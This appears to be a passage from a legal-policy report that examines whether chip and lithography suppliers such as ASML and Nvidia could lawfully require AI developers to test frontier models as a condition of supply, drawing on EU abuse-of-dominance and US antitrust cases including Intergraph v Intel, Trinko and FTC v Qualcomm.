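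The authority nevertheless fined Google more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). The authority had tried to satisfy the *Bronner* test by finding that drivers had no convenient and safe alternative, according to *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (2025), a presentation by Castillo de la Torre, a director in the Commission's legal service speaking in a personal capacity. That was hard to argue, since drivers could still use JuicePass on their phones.

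In February 2025, the Court of Justice made the argument unnecessary by ruling that indispensability doesn't matter when a company has developed a platform for others to use, as Google had. A refusal can be abusive even if it only makes the other company's app less attractive. Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) also notes that a dominant platform may have to develop the missing technical link itself.

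Google could still justify a refusal if, for example, access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it were technically impossible, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). The lack of a template, or the difficulty of writing one, is not enough by itself. But Google may take the time the work reasonably requires and ask for a fair contribution to the cost, from which it can also benefit. If it ignores a request, a court may treat this as evidence that it had no good reason to refuse. Italy's Council of State still had to decide Google's appeal in line with the ruling, as Foo reported for Reuters.

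The security defence in *Android Auto* covers dangers to Google's own platform. ASML could use the same reasoning to withhold software from a chipmaker whose network was so insecure that hackers might steal ASML's designs or damage its machines. ASML couldn't easily use it to demand tests of an AI model, because even a model that helps someone make a weapon doesn't endanger the EUV machine that printed the chips it runs on.

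### Safety as a public interest

ASML would therefore need a defence based on the public interest, which the European Commission's guidelines accept. The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 3 September 2026 and withdrew the guidance it had used since 2009, according to its overview of the reform, *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that the final version relies less on presumptions of harm than the 2024 draft did. The guidelines do not bind EU or national courts. They cover conduct that excludes competitors, but the Commission says their principles on justification also apply to other abuses, such as unfair contract terms.

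The guidelines list public health, product safety and network safety among the aims that can justify restrictive conduct, and allow for others. The aim must be "genuine and objectively defined", a test the Commission treats as met if the aim comes from legislation, official but non-binding rules, or an impartial standard-setting process. The restriction must also be proportionate, so it is not justified if a milder measure would achieve the same result. The dominant company bears the burden of proof and needs solid evidence.

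Under these rules, if ASML wrote its own safety standard, a buyer could say that it was acting, as Hilti did, on its private view of what is dangerous. If ASML copied the standard from the AI Act, the buyer could say that it was enforcing the law against other companies, which the Commission says is not a dominant company's task. Copying is still better, because it gives the condition an objective definition. But the safest solution is for a public authority to require or approve the condition, as the British patent office did for the cartridge strips. The Commission's own example of a valid safety reason is a company that refuses to sell dangerous substances to certain customers because of a public ban. A Dutch export licence with a safety condition would be fairly close to that.

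A second defence would rely on efficiency. ASML would have to prove that its condition benefits consumers enough to outweigh the harm to competition, that the condition is necessary for those benefits, and that it leaves effective competition in place. The argument has some basis, because a serious AI accident would harm chip buyers too. But the Commission normally wants a direct causal link and gives less weight to more distant benefits. The link from an EUV contract to a prevented accident passes through several companies and would be almost impossible to measure.

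A third argument avoids the need for a justification. The EU courts have held that some conduct falls outside Article 102 if it isn't anticompetitive by nature and serves a legitimate public interest, and the Commission acknowledges this in a footnote. This may be the best legal argument for a neutral safety condition, but it is untested. The principle developed largely in cases about professional and sports bodies, which have an accepted role in making rules for their members, while ASML has no such role in AI.

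Suppliers that compete with the developers they judge face more legal risk. In its 2023 ruling on the European Super League, a proposed football competition, the Court of Justice examined the power of FIFA and UEFA to approve new competitions while running their own. Under the Commission's more general guidelines, a dominant company in this position probably commits an abuse if it can exclude rivals under rules that aren't transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. Google rents out computing power and trains frontier models, so if it were dominant in cloud services, it would need rules that meet this standard, and preferably an outside assessor, before it made safety tests a condition of renting.

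The General Court rejected a safety argument from the drug company AstraZeneca partly because none of the company's internal documents supported it. Any supplier that plans to plead AI safety should therefore be able to produce board papers, written before anyone complained, that discuss the danger and explain why the supplier rejected milder measures.

### Equal treatment and unrelated promises

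Two of the examples of abuse listed in Article 102 are directly relevant to a safety condition. Paragraph (c) prohibits a dominant company from applying "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" if this puts some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. Paragraph (d) prohibits it from making a contract depend on extra obligations that "by their nature or according to commercial usage, have no connection" with the contract's subject. For example, suppose ASML required every chipmaker to make its customers test any frontier models they develop, and chipmakers that refused paid more for their machines or received them later.

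In *MEO* (2018), the Court of Justice explained what counts as a competitive disadvantage. MEO, a Portuguese pay-television company, complained that the only body licensing performers' rights in Portugal charged it more than it charged its competitor NOS. The court said a price difference counts only if it is capable of distorting competition between the two customers, although nobody has to prove an actual, measurable loss. Relevant facts include the supplier's market power, the customers' bargaining power, the size and duration of the price difference, and whether the supplier has a strategy to exclude one of the customers. The court noted that a supplier with no business in its customers' market normally has no reason to push one of them out. It also took into account that the fees were a small part of MEO's costs.

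*MEO* would help ASML defend a surcharge. On the rough figures used earlier, a 5% surcharge on an EUV machine would add only about $5 to the cost of an accelerator, so a customer would struggle to argue that it distorted competition. But if TSMC received a machine six months before Samsung because TSMC's customers had accepted the tests, Samsung could lose far more than a surcharge would cost it. The surcharge is therefore fairly safe under paragraph (c), but delaying deliveries, which is the stronger lever, is open to challenge.

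ASML's strongest argument under paragraph (c) is that it offers every chipmaker the same published terms, and that any chipmaker can avoid the penalty by signing. The chipmaker's strongest reply is that identical terms may affect chipmakers very differently. A foundry that makes accelerators for many AI companies has to persuade all of them, while a chipmaker with few such customers can sign easily. ASML also can't prove that two sales aren't equivalent just by pointing out that one buyer rejected its condition, since any supplier could then excuse discrimination by inventing a condition. ASML probably has the better case, as long as the penalty is small and chipmakers only have to pass on the clause. If they had to guarantee that every developer complied, the unequal burden would become a serious problem.

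Paragraph (d) is a bigger obstacle. The chipmaker can argue that it is buying a lithography machine, and that nothing about the machine depends on whether a company several contracts away has tested an AI model. The same machine also prints chips for phones and cars. The supplier can't rely on commercial usage either, because no chokepoint supplier is known to have asked for such tests.

ASML could answer that chipmakers buy EUV machines largely to make AI chips, so the use of those chips is part of what the contract is for. It could also point out that companies in this trade already accept terms about final use. This argument is reasonable, but sellers impose those terms because export controls require them, not on their own initiative. Even a clear connection to the contract's purpose doesn't make a clause lawful. The nails and cartridge strips in *Hilti* plainly belonged together, but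 the court still condemned Hilti for tying their sale.

The objection under paragraph (d) seems stronger than the defence when a contract for lithography machines includes a clause about testing AI models. ASML could more easily defend a narrower clause requiring chipmakers to report unusually large orders of AI accelerators, because that concerns the machine's direct output and the chipmaker's own conduct. Testing would fit more naturally into a cloud company's contract with a developer, because the developer rents the computers to train or run the model being tested.

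### The French investigation of Nvidia

Nvidia's products are closer to AI models than ASML's machines are, and it is already under investigation in Europe. French investigators raided its offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case. In a 2024 study of generative AI, the French competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. That year, Reuters reported that the authority was preparing formal charges, according to Silicon UK's *France Prepares Formal Nvidia Antitrust Charges*.

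Two years later, no charges had become public. On 9 July 2026 Umberto Berkani, who heads the authority's investigations, told reporters that "we are nearing the end of the investigation" but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Three days later, PYMNTS reported in *France Nears Decision on Potential Antitrust Charges Against Nvidia* (2026) that the authority still had to decide whether to formally accuse Nvidia. The authority doesn't appear to have announced a decision by early December.

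The known concerns are about competition, and nothing suggests that the authority has considered safety conditions. But if it found Nvidia dominant, customers could more easily challenge any conditions that Nvidia attached to its chips. The EU's submission to the OECD in late 2025 already called dominant suppliers' products, particularly graphics processors, "almost indispensable", and warned that a large company might use investments in small AI developers to shut out others. The case could also lead to new terms of supply. The Commission ended its investigation of Broadcom in 2020 by making the company's own promises binding, including a promise not to make the supply of certain chips in Europe depend on buying its other products. Similar promises from Nvidia could rule out some kinds of conditions, so anyone who wanted safety conditions on AI chips would have good reason to ask the authority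 to allow for them.

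## Intel and Intergraph: when a US chipmaker withholds supply

A dominant supplier in Europe may have to justify the conditions it attaches to its sales, but in the United States it has to do so only if a court first finds that it has harmed competition. The leading US chip case on this question involved Intergraph, which made workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers use for design work.

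### How Intergraph lost its early access

Until 1993 Intergraph built its workstations around its own processor, the Clipper. After Intel assured it of supply on fair and reasonable terms, Intergraph switched to Intel's processors and stopped developing the Clipper. According to the trial judge in *Intergraph Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (Nelson, 1998), by 1996 Intel was taking in $14.6 billion of the $16.6 billion that buyers spent on processors for desktops, laptops, servers and workstations.

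Intergraph needed early samples and confidential technical details as well as finished chips, because a computer maker designs each machine around a processor that isn't on sale yet. Intel provided the samples and details under non-disclosure agreements that it had drafted and that either company could end at any time without giving a reason.

Intergraph still owned the Clipper patents, and in late 1996 it began accusing other computer makers of infringing them by using Intel's processors. Those companies asked Intel to protect them, and Intel asked Intergraph for a licence. Intel then proposed an exchange of licences, and later put a clause into new non-disclosure agreements that would have given Intel the patents for free. When Intergraph refused to sign, Intel shut Intergraph out of the new projects. Intergraph sued in November 1997, and Intel responded by ending the existing agreements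 and demanding its confidential information back.

Intel kept selling Intergraph ordinary chips, but its own witness conceded that a customer without an allocation from Intel would get a new processor 30 to 90 days after its release. Intergraph received its samples of one new Pentium II in January 1998, on the same day that its competitors announced finished machines that used it. An Intel representative even refused to tell Intergraph the address of the web page where Intel had posted the public information.

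In April 1998 Nelson ordered Intel to give Intergraph chips, samples and technical information on the terms its competitors received. He treated all three as essential facilities, and thought the companies could settle their patent dispute without linking it to supply. He also found that Intergraph would lose its place in the market after a delay of 30 to 90 days.

### Why the appeal court sided with Intel

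In November 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit cancelled the order by two votes to none (*Court Sides With Intel in Antitrust Battle*, Los Angeles Times). The opinion (*Intergraph Corporation v. Intel Corporation*, FindLaw) rests mainly on the fact that the two companies didn't compete in any market that Intel dominated. Intel dominated processors, which Intergraph no longer made, and had no monopoly in graphics subsystems, in which both companies had an interest.

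Intergraph's dependence on Intel therefore made no difference. The judges said that no court had applied the essential facility theory unless the facility's owner competed with the company it shut out. They also saw nothing illegal in Intel's demand for patents, because companies often trade patent rights to settle a dispute. The trial judge had found no good business reason for Intel's conduct, but the appeal court said Intel didn't need one because it had no duty to deal with Intergraph.

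Intergraph's antitrust claims failed again on a second appeal in 2001, when Judge Newman restated the earlier ruling. But Intel agreed to pay $300 million to settle Intergraph's patent suit in Alabama, and the two companies licensed patents to each other (Intel, 2002).

The ruling gives a chip supplier a lot of freedom. Intel had made early access depend on a demand that benefited only Intel, and the court still found no likely violation. A demand for safety testing should be easier to defend. But Intel also won because its contracts expressly allowed it to stop sharing information. A supplier that had promised five years of deliveries without mentioning safety couldn't add a safety condition in the second year, because the buyer could sue for breach of contract without relying on antitrust law.

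### What the FTC got Intel to accept

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust enforcer, had sued Intel in June 1998 over the same conduct towards its customers Intergraph, Compaq and Digital Equipment. According to the FTC's *Intel Corp.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment and Commissioner Statements* (1999), Compaq and Digital quickly signed licences with Intel, while Intergraph could hold out because it had won its court order.

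In response to the objection that these companies were customers, not competitors, the FTC argued that Intel was protecting its processor monopoly by collecting patented technology that rival processor makers couldn't get. It also argued that customers would invent less if Intel could force them to hand over the results. And a computer maker that couldn't enforce its patents, it said, would find it harder to build a brand strong enough to sell machines without Intel's chips.

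Intel settled without admitting it had broken the law, and the FTC voted three to one to make the settlement final. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (1999), which ran until August 2009, Intel could not withhold advance technical information from an existing customer, or base decisions about supplying processors on a patent dispute. Customers could sue Intel for damages without losing access. But if a customer wanted a court to stop Intel from making a processor, Intel no longer had to help it use that processor.

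The order left Intel free to cut supply for business reasons unrelated to the dispute. Its examples included a shortage, a customer's payment history, and a customer's breach of an agreement about the supply or use of the chips. Under the last of these, if Intel had sold processors with a contract limiting their use for safety reasons, the order would probably have let it cut off a buyer that broke the limit.

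The FTC's main complaint was that Intel used supply to get something valuable for itself. A badly designed safety condition could let a chipmaker do the same. If Nvidia required developers to send it the test results for their unreleased models, it would learn which developers were ahead and what they might need from its competitors. This is another reason to leave the checking to an outside tester.

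Commissioner Orson Swindle, who voted against the order, doubted that anyone could enforce it. Whether Intel had violated it would depend on the reasons for Intel's decision, and he thought Intel was unlikely to keep records showing that a patent dispute was the real reason. An authority that suspected a supplier of using safety as a pretext would have the same trouble proving it, especially during a shortage, when a delivery could be late for many innocent reasons.

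The settlement became final three months before the appeals court ruled for Intel on much the same facts. Intel had accepted ten years of restrictions that a private customer couldn't have won in court. A supplier planning a safety condition has to consider both what a judge would order and what an agency might press it to accept.

### From railway bridges to telephone lines

The appeal court relied on a line of decisions under the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 of the Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to do so.

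The essential facility idea comes from *Terminal Railroad* (1912). A group of railways had gained control of the terminals, bridges and switching yards that served St. Louis, and competing railways needed them to reach the city. The Supreme Court required the group to admit other railways on just and reasonable terms, which is close to what people now call FRAND.

Seven years later, *Colgate* established the opposite principle. Colgate, a soap maker, had refused to sell to dealers that undercut its suggested prices. The Court held that a manufacturer with no purpose of creating or keeping a monopoly may use "his own independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal" and may announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. This is the best American precedent for a safety condition. Under it, a supplier could publish a safety policy and refuse to sell to companies that don't follow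 it.

*Colgate* protects a decision that the supplier makes alone. Once a buyer signs a promise in return for supply, the two have an agreement, and section 1 applies. Courts usually judge such agreements by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. A supplier therefore has to choose between a policy, which has stronger legal protection, and a contract, which has more practical effect. Flow-down clauses need contracts, so a supplier several steps away from AI developers can't rely on *Colgate* alone.

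In *Otter Tail* (1973), a power company that sold electricity to homes and businesses in small towns refused to sell wholesale power to towns that wanted to run their own systems, or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. The Supreme Court found that it had refused to sell "solely to prevent municipal power systems from eroding its monopolistic position", in words that a U.S. Department of Justice report quotes. A lower court set out a general test ten years later in *MCI v AT&T*, a dispute over access to AT&T's local telephone network. The company asking for access must show that:

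1. a monopolist controls the essential facility;
2. a competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it;
3. the monopolist denies the competitor the use of it; and
4. the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

A chipmaker that ASML turned away would fail this test, because it isn't one of ASML's competitors.

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) took a single company's duty to deal further than any other Supreme Court decision. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint six-day ticket and divided the revenue by how many skiers used each mountain. The larger company then offered to continue only if Highlands took a fixed 12.5%, well below its usual share. One of the larger company's directors later admitted that he had wanted to make an offer Highlands "could not accept". The company also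 refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years, and a jury awarded it $2.5 million, tripled under antitrust law. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, upheld the verdict. He emphasised that the larger company had ended a long-standing arrangement that skiers liked, and that the jury had found no valid business reason for ending it.

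### Why Trinko makes a duty to deal rare

In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court did not overrule *Aspen Skiing* but made it very hard to use. A 1996 law required Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to let competitors use its network, but Verizon failed to process many of their orders. Regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to its competitors, and a customer of one competitor then sued under the Sherman Act.

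The Court held that Verizon's failure to meet its duties under the 1996 law was not an antitrust violation, and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. In that case, the ski company had ended a voluntary arrangement that was presumably profitable, and had refused to sell its rival tickets at full price, though it sold them to everyone else. It seemed to be giving up profit now to weaken a rival and earn more later. Verizon had never voluntarily dealt with its competitors and didn't sell them anything it offered to the public, so the Court could infer nothing about its motives from its reluctance to deal with them.

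The Court was also cautious because companies may invest less if they have to share what they build, and because judges are badly placed to set prices, quantities and other terms of supply and may punish healthy competition by mistake. It added that an antitrust claim adds little where a regulator already supervises access. The Court said that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, which lower courts had developed, and saw no need to decide whether to. It also quoted *Colgate* on a company's freedom to choose its customers, but left out the opening condition that the company has no purpose to monopolise.

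*Trinko* matters for conditions as well as refusals. In *linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to sell to its rivals has no duty to offer them favourable terms either. In the United States, a supplier that could lawfully refuse to sell can usually attach a condition to the sale, and a buyer can't ask a court to improve it. An appeal court reasoned similarly about a chip supplier in *FTC v Qualcomm*, which also involved FRAND promises on patents. EU law differs, since *Slovak Telekom* makes unfair terms easier to challenge than a refusal.

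This freedom doesn't let a supplier use its terms to keep customers away from a competitor, and *Trinko* didn't change that. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the Supreme Court found an attempt to monopolise when the only newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Court went too far. The magazine Antitrust (2012) noted that *Aspen Skiing* had gone from "bedrock law" to the edge of the doctrine in two decades, and that not even the three justices who wrote separately in *Trinko* defended it. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the Court for deferring to monopolists and disparaging doctrines it had recently accepted. A future Court could agree, but a supplier deciding today would plan on the basis that *Trinko* is still the law.

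### A supplier with no AI business

Suppose that the American toolmaker KLA refused to supply Intel's factories unless Intel required its customers to test any frontier models they trained, and that Intel had no substitute for KLA's tools. Intel would be in Intergraph's position, and a monopolisation claim against KLA would almost certainly fail. KLA makes no chips and trains no frontier models, so it would gain no market by weakening Intel. Intel might lose billions of dollars, but its claim would require harm to competition, not just to one customer.

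KLA would face more legal risk under section 1, because the testing clause is an agreement. Start-ups that couldn't afford the tests might argue that KLA and Intel had agreed on terms that would leave AI development to a few large companies. They would have to show substantial harm to competition among developers, which would be difficult if the tests were cheap or applied only to the most expensive models.

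If they succeeded, a safety argument might not be enough to defend the clause. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to unsafe buildings. Unlike KLA and Intel, the engineers were competitors acting together, but the Court reasoned broadly that a defence must show that a restraint helps competition and cannot rest on the claim that competition is dangerous. American law thus gives a supplier more freedom than EU law before anyone proves harm to competition, but perhaps less room to argue the public interest afterwards.

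### A supplier that competes with its customers

Nvidia would be more exposed because it dominates AI accelerators, it has invested in developers including OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and some of its largest customers design their own accelerators. Those customers resemble Digital, which bought Intel's processors while making a rival processor, Alpha.

If Nvidia adopted a testing condition and then stopped supplying Google for not meeting it, Google could argue that Nvidia was using safety to damage a rival chip designer and protect its monopoly. Google rents Nvidia's chips to cloud customers, but it also offers them its own accelerators. Intergraph could not make this argument because it had abandoned its own chip, the Clipper.

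*Aspen Skiing* would make matters worse for Nvidia. A supplier that enforces a safety condition gives up profitable sales, often to customers it has served for years. This looks like a sacrifice for safety if the supplier has no stake in its customers' market, but if it competes with the customer it turned away, a court may suspect that it expects to earn the money back once its rival is weaker.

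A developer in which Nvidia holds no shares would have a harder case than Google. It could argue that the condition favoured OpenAI, and Nvidia's investment in OpenAI would be useful evidence of a motive. But Nvidia has no monopoly in frontier models, and Intergraph lost partly because Intel had no monopoly in graphics. The developer would probably have to show a dangerous probability that Nvidia, or a company it controlled, would monopolise the market for models. That is hard to believe when Nvidia holds minority stakes in several competing developers.

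Nvidia could reduce the risk by applying the condition to its own models and to the developers it has invested in. It should also avoid any term that treats buyers worse for using another company's chips. A condition that only its rivals found hard to meet would still expose Nvidia to a lawsuit, even if the wording were neutral.

### Discounts for safer buyers

Price has its own statute. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which Congress passed to protect small shops from chain stores, restricts sellers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods. A buyer that pays more generally has to show that:

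- the seller made at least two actual sales, at about the same time, of goods of like grade and quality;
- the goods were for use or resale in the United States, and at least one sale crossed state lines; and
- the price difference may harm competition, for example between the buyer that paid less and the one that paid more.

A discount on accelerators for cloud companies that require their customers to test frontier models could meet all of these. At the assumed price of $30,000, a 5% discount is worth $1,500 per accelerator, or $150 million on an order of 100,000. A cloud company that paid full price could plausibly say that this affected its ability to compete. The Act is much less of a threat to ASML because most of its machines go to factories in Asia. The Act also doesn't cover services, so a cloud company could discount rented computing power without breaching it.

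The Act lets a seller defend a price difference that reflects its own costs of making, selling or delivering the goods, or that matches a competitor's offer. Neither defence suits a safety discount, because testing a model doesn't make a chip cheaper to produce. A better defence is that the discount was available to every buyer, which courts accept only if buyers could realistically have obtained it. In *Morton Salt* (1948), the Supreme Court rejected a quantity discount that was formally open to everyone but that only a few large chains bought enough salt to earn. A safety discount would be fairly secure if any cloud company could qualify by adding a standard clause to its contracts, but much less secure if qualifying required a testing laboratory that only the largest could afford.

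The Act also preserves a seller's right to choose its customers. A supplier may therefore run less risk under this statute by refusing to sell to a buyer than by charging that buyer 5% more.

For more than two decades the government hardly used the Act. The FTC revived it in December 2024 by suing Southern Glazer's, the largest US wine and spirits distributor, for allegedly charging small shops more than large chains. In January 2025 it sued PepsiCo for allegedly giving one big retailer better promotional terms than its competitors. After the change of administration, the FTC dropped the PepsiCo case in May 2025 but kept the one against Southern Glazer's, which had survived a motion to dismiss the month before. Both cases involved the kind of small shopkeeper Congress meant to protect in 1936, so they suggest the FTC would have little interest in challenging a safety discount on AI chips.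 But a cloud company that paid more could sue on its own, because the law lets private buyers seek three times their losses.

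## Qualcomm and the patent cases: what FRAND means in a dispute

A supplier that sold on FRAND terms with a safety condition would eventually face a buyer who called the terms unfair. Judges have heard that complaint most often in the mobile phone industry, where companies have sued each other over FRAND promises for many years. Qualcomm, an American company that designs phone chips, also set a commercial condition that closely resembles a safety condition. It sold its chips only to customers that had signed a separate agreement.

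### Why patent owners promise FRAND terms

A phone made by one company has to work on a network built by another, so the industry agrees on technical standards such as 4G. Anyone who follows a standard must use the patented inventions built into it, and the patents on those inventions are called standard-essential patents. Without some limit, the owner of one such patent could ask a court to stop the sale of 4G phones, or demand a high fee not to.

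Standards bodies ask patent owners to promise in advance that they will license their essential patents. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a French association, gives an owner three months to promise irrevocably to license on FRAND terms, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Statement of Facts and Issues* in a dispute between Apple and the patent owner Optis. In return, a place in the standard guarantees the owner's invention a market, while technologies left out may disappear. The US Telecommunications Industry Association asks owners to license "all applicants" on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019) in the Qualcomm case.

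ETSI leaves the price to the companies and doesn't check whether a patent is valid or essential. Owners have declared tens of thousands of patents, many of them wrongly, because a bigger collection can justify a bigger royalty. A safety scheme that relied on developers' own declarations would probably have the same problem, since a declaration would be easy to make and would bring access to scarce chips.

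### No license, no chips

Qualcomm had one division that sold modem chips, which connect a phone to the network, and another that licensed its patents. Under a rule called patent exhaustion, a patent owner's rights in an item normally end once the owner sells it. A phone maker that bought a Qualcomm chip could therefore argue that it had already paid for the patents in it, and Huawei was making that argument by 2013. Qualcomm responded by selling chips only to phone makers that had first taken a patent licence, a policy the industry called "no license, no chips".

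The licence usually cost 5% of the phone's wholesale price. Qualcomm later capped the price used in this calculation at $400, so the royalty at that rate was at most $20 a phone. Phone makers owed it even on phones that used another company's modem chip. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Qualcomm's licensing division earned $7.7 billion in 2016, more than the combined total for twelve other patent licensors.

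The threat behind the policy was strong because a phone maker may start work with a chip supplier two years before a phone goes on sale. In February 2012 Qualcomm stopped all shipments to Sony's phone business, which had no licence after a change of ownership and was still negotiating one. Sony's chief executive sent Qualcomm's president an email headed "urgent". Qualcomm's management later testified that the stoppage was a mistake, but the company had threatened Sony's supply again eight months after the stoppage. In 2015 a senior Qualcomm executive noted, after talks with Motorola, that a colleague was "constantly threatening to cut off chip supply".

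A safety condition would use the same pressure as Qualcomm's condition. But Qualcomm made billions of dollars from its condition, which concerned patents it had already promised to license on FRAND terms, and neither need be true of a safety condition.

### Why Qualcomm lost in California and won on appeal

The FTC sued Qualcomm in January 2017. After a ten-day trial, Judge Lucy Koh ruled in May 2019 that the company had broken both main sections of the Sherman Act. She largely disregarded the testimony of Qualcomm's executives because their emails and notes contradicted it. In her view, Qualcomm used its chips to extract excessive royalties from phone makers. Phone makers paid these royalties even when they chose a competitor's chips, so she considered them a kind of tax on those chips.

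Koh ordered Qualcomm to stop supplying chips only to customers with a licence, and to renegotiate licences without threatening customers' chip supply, the law firm Perkins Coie reported. According to IPWatchdog's *Judge Koh Delivers Qualcomm Brutal Defeat Despite Apple’s Proven Manipulation* (2019), Qualcomm also had to license rival chipmakers on FRAND terms, let a court or arbitrator settle those terms if necessary, and report to the FTC for seven years.

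Most of this never took effect. The appeal court suspended part of the order in August 2019, and the US Justice Department sided with Qualcomm against the FTC, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2020). The Defense and Energy Departments also supported Qualcomm, citing national security. On 11 August 2020, the court reversed the ruling in full in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (opinion by Callahan, 2020).

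The appeal judges found that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license rival chipmakers, because its conduct was unlike that of the ski company in *Aspen Skiing*. Contract and patent law could deal with any breach of its FRAND promise. The judges also rejected the comparison of Qualcomm's royalties to a tax on competitors, since a phone maker owed the same royalty whichever company's chips it bought. High royalties might hurt phone makers, but they were customers, and the FTC had to show harm to competition among chipmakers. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that it also helped Qualcomm's case that the company applied its licensing policy uniformly. The FTC did not take the case to the Supreme Court.

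Callahan added that Qualcomm might have broken the law if it had done the reverse and licensed its patents only to phone makers that bought its chips, because that would have pushed them away from its rivals. By the same logic, Nvidia would face less legal risk with a testing clause that covered every frontier model, whichever company's chips trained it, than with one that excused developers who bought only from Nvidia.

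### Why Asian authorities disagreed

South Korea's competition authority fined Qualcomm $927 million, about 1.03 trillion won, in a written order of January 2017. It found that Qualcomm had refused or restricted licences to rival chipmakers, made chip supply depend on a licence, and forced terms on phone makers. Seoul's High Court rejected the last finding in December 2019 but accepted the other two and kept the whole fine. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld that result in April 2023, eight years after the authority told Qualcomm about the investigation.

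China's case ended in a settlement in February 2015. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which then enforced part of China's competition law, fined Qualcomm 6.088 billion yuan, or about $975 million. For phones sold in China, Qualcomm had to offer licences to its essential Chinese patents separately from its other patents. It could still charge a 5% royalty on most phones, but only on 65% of the price, so the effective rate was 3.25%.

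Qualcomm agreed not to make chip sales depend on licence terms that the NDRC considered unreasonable. It could still refuse to sell chips to companies with no licence, or to customers that wouldn't report their phone sales. Qualcomm avoided a harsher result by offering to work with the Chinese foundry SMIC on production technology and to put about $150 million into a Chinese research investment fund, according to notes for a board presentation cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

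Taiwan fined Qualcomm $778 million in 2017 for similar practices. A year later, Taiwan settled for a small part of the fine and Qualcomm's promise to invest $700 million there.

South Korea therefore prohibited the link between chips and licences but left most of the licence terms alone. China kept the link and changed the terms, while the United States allowed both the link and the terms. These outcomes differ partly because the laws differ. American antitrust law doesn't forbid high prices, whereas Chinese law protects customers from unfairly high prices and unreasonable terms. The Korean authority also gave much more weight to the FRAND promise than the American judges did, and objected that Qualcomm had used its chips to avoid the fair negotiation it had promised.

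National interest probably mattered as well. South Korea and China have large phone makers that paid Qualcomm's royalties, while Qualcomm is American and American security officials supported it. The Chinese and Taiwanese settlements included investments that did not increase competition in phone chips. A supplier that imposed a safety condition could expect foreign authorities to ask who gained from it, and perhaps to ask for something in return for accepting it.

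A chokepoint supplier with customers in several countries can't rely on the most permissive country's law. ASML sells to Samsung and SK hynix, so the Korean authority could object to a safety condition that American courts would accept. The Korean ruling against Qualcomm is a weaker precedent against ASML than it looks, because ASML has made no FRAND promise about EUV machines and would collect no royalties through the condition. But it shows that an authority may object to making supply conditional on other terms, even if those terms are reasonable.

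### How a court judges the buyer

In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide when a patent owner that has promised FRAND terms may still seek a ban on a competitor's products. Huawei had sued ZTE, another Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, in Germany in 2011 after talks about a 4G patent failed. A ban would put ZTE under heavy pressure to accept whatever price Huawei asked, but without the threat of one, ZTE could use the invention for years and pay late or never.

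The court held that the owner doesn't abuse a dominant position by seeking a ban if it has kept to a fixed procedure and the user has not:

1. Before suing, the owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, which states the royalty and how the owner calculated it.
4. The user replies promptly and in good faith. If it rejects the offer, it makes a specific written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
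5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, a user that is already using the invention provides security, such as a bank guarantee, and accounts for its past use.
6. If the companies still can't agree, they may jointly ask an independent third party to set the royalty.

The user is allowed to dispute the patent's validity during the procedure, but not to stall. About half of the steps are duties of the user, so the procedure tests the user's conduct as well as the patent holder's. Lawyers call a user that meets these duties a "willing licensee", and a user that doesn't can lose the protection of the FRAND promise.

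English courts have required a firmer commitment from manufacturers. Apple argued that it needn't accept a licence until a court had found a patent valid and infringed and had set the terms. A judge decided in 2021 that Apple couldn't rely on Optis's FRAND promise unless it agreed in advance to take whatever licence the court later set. The Court of Appeal confirmed in October 2022 that a manufacturer must make this commitment or face a ban, as Managing IP's *Court of Appeal upholds landmark Apple v Optis ruling* reported. Apple gave the commitment, and Optis later gave a matching one.

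A patent owner with a FRAND duty therefore has to deal with every company that negotiates fairly, but it can still act against one that doesn't.

A "safe buyer" test could work much the same way. The supplier would say which of the buyer's models the condition covered, and the buyer would say whether it accepted testing in principle. The supplier would then propose specific tests, a laboratory and the cost. A buyer that objected would have a few weeks to suggest another way to check for the same danger, and an independent panel would settle any remaining disagreement. A buyer that cooperated would keep its place in the queue even if the panel preferred the supplier's tests, but one that ignored letters or rejected every laboratory would lose it.

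Some of the procedure would need changing. Delay usually helps a patent user, who already has the invention, but in a dispute over chips or machines it helps the supplier, because the buyer can't use them until they arrive. The strictest deadlines should therefore fall on the supplier. The security in the fifth step doesn't transfer easily, because a bank guarantee can cover a late royalty but money can't undo the release of a dangerous model. While the dispute continued, a developer might instead have to postpone the release or let a laboratory chosen by the panel test the model.

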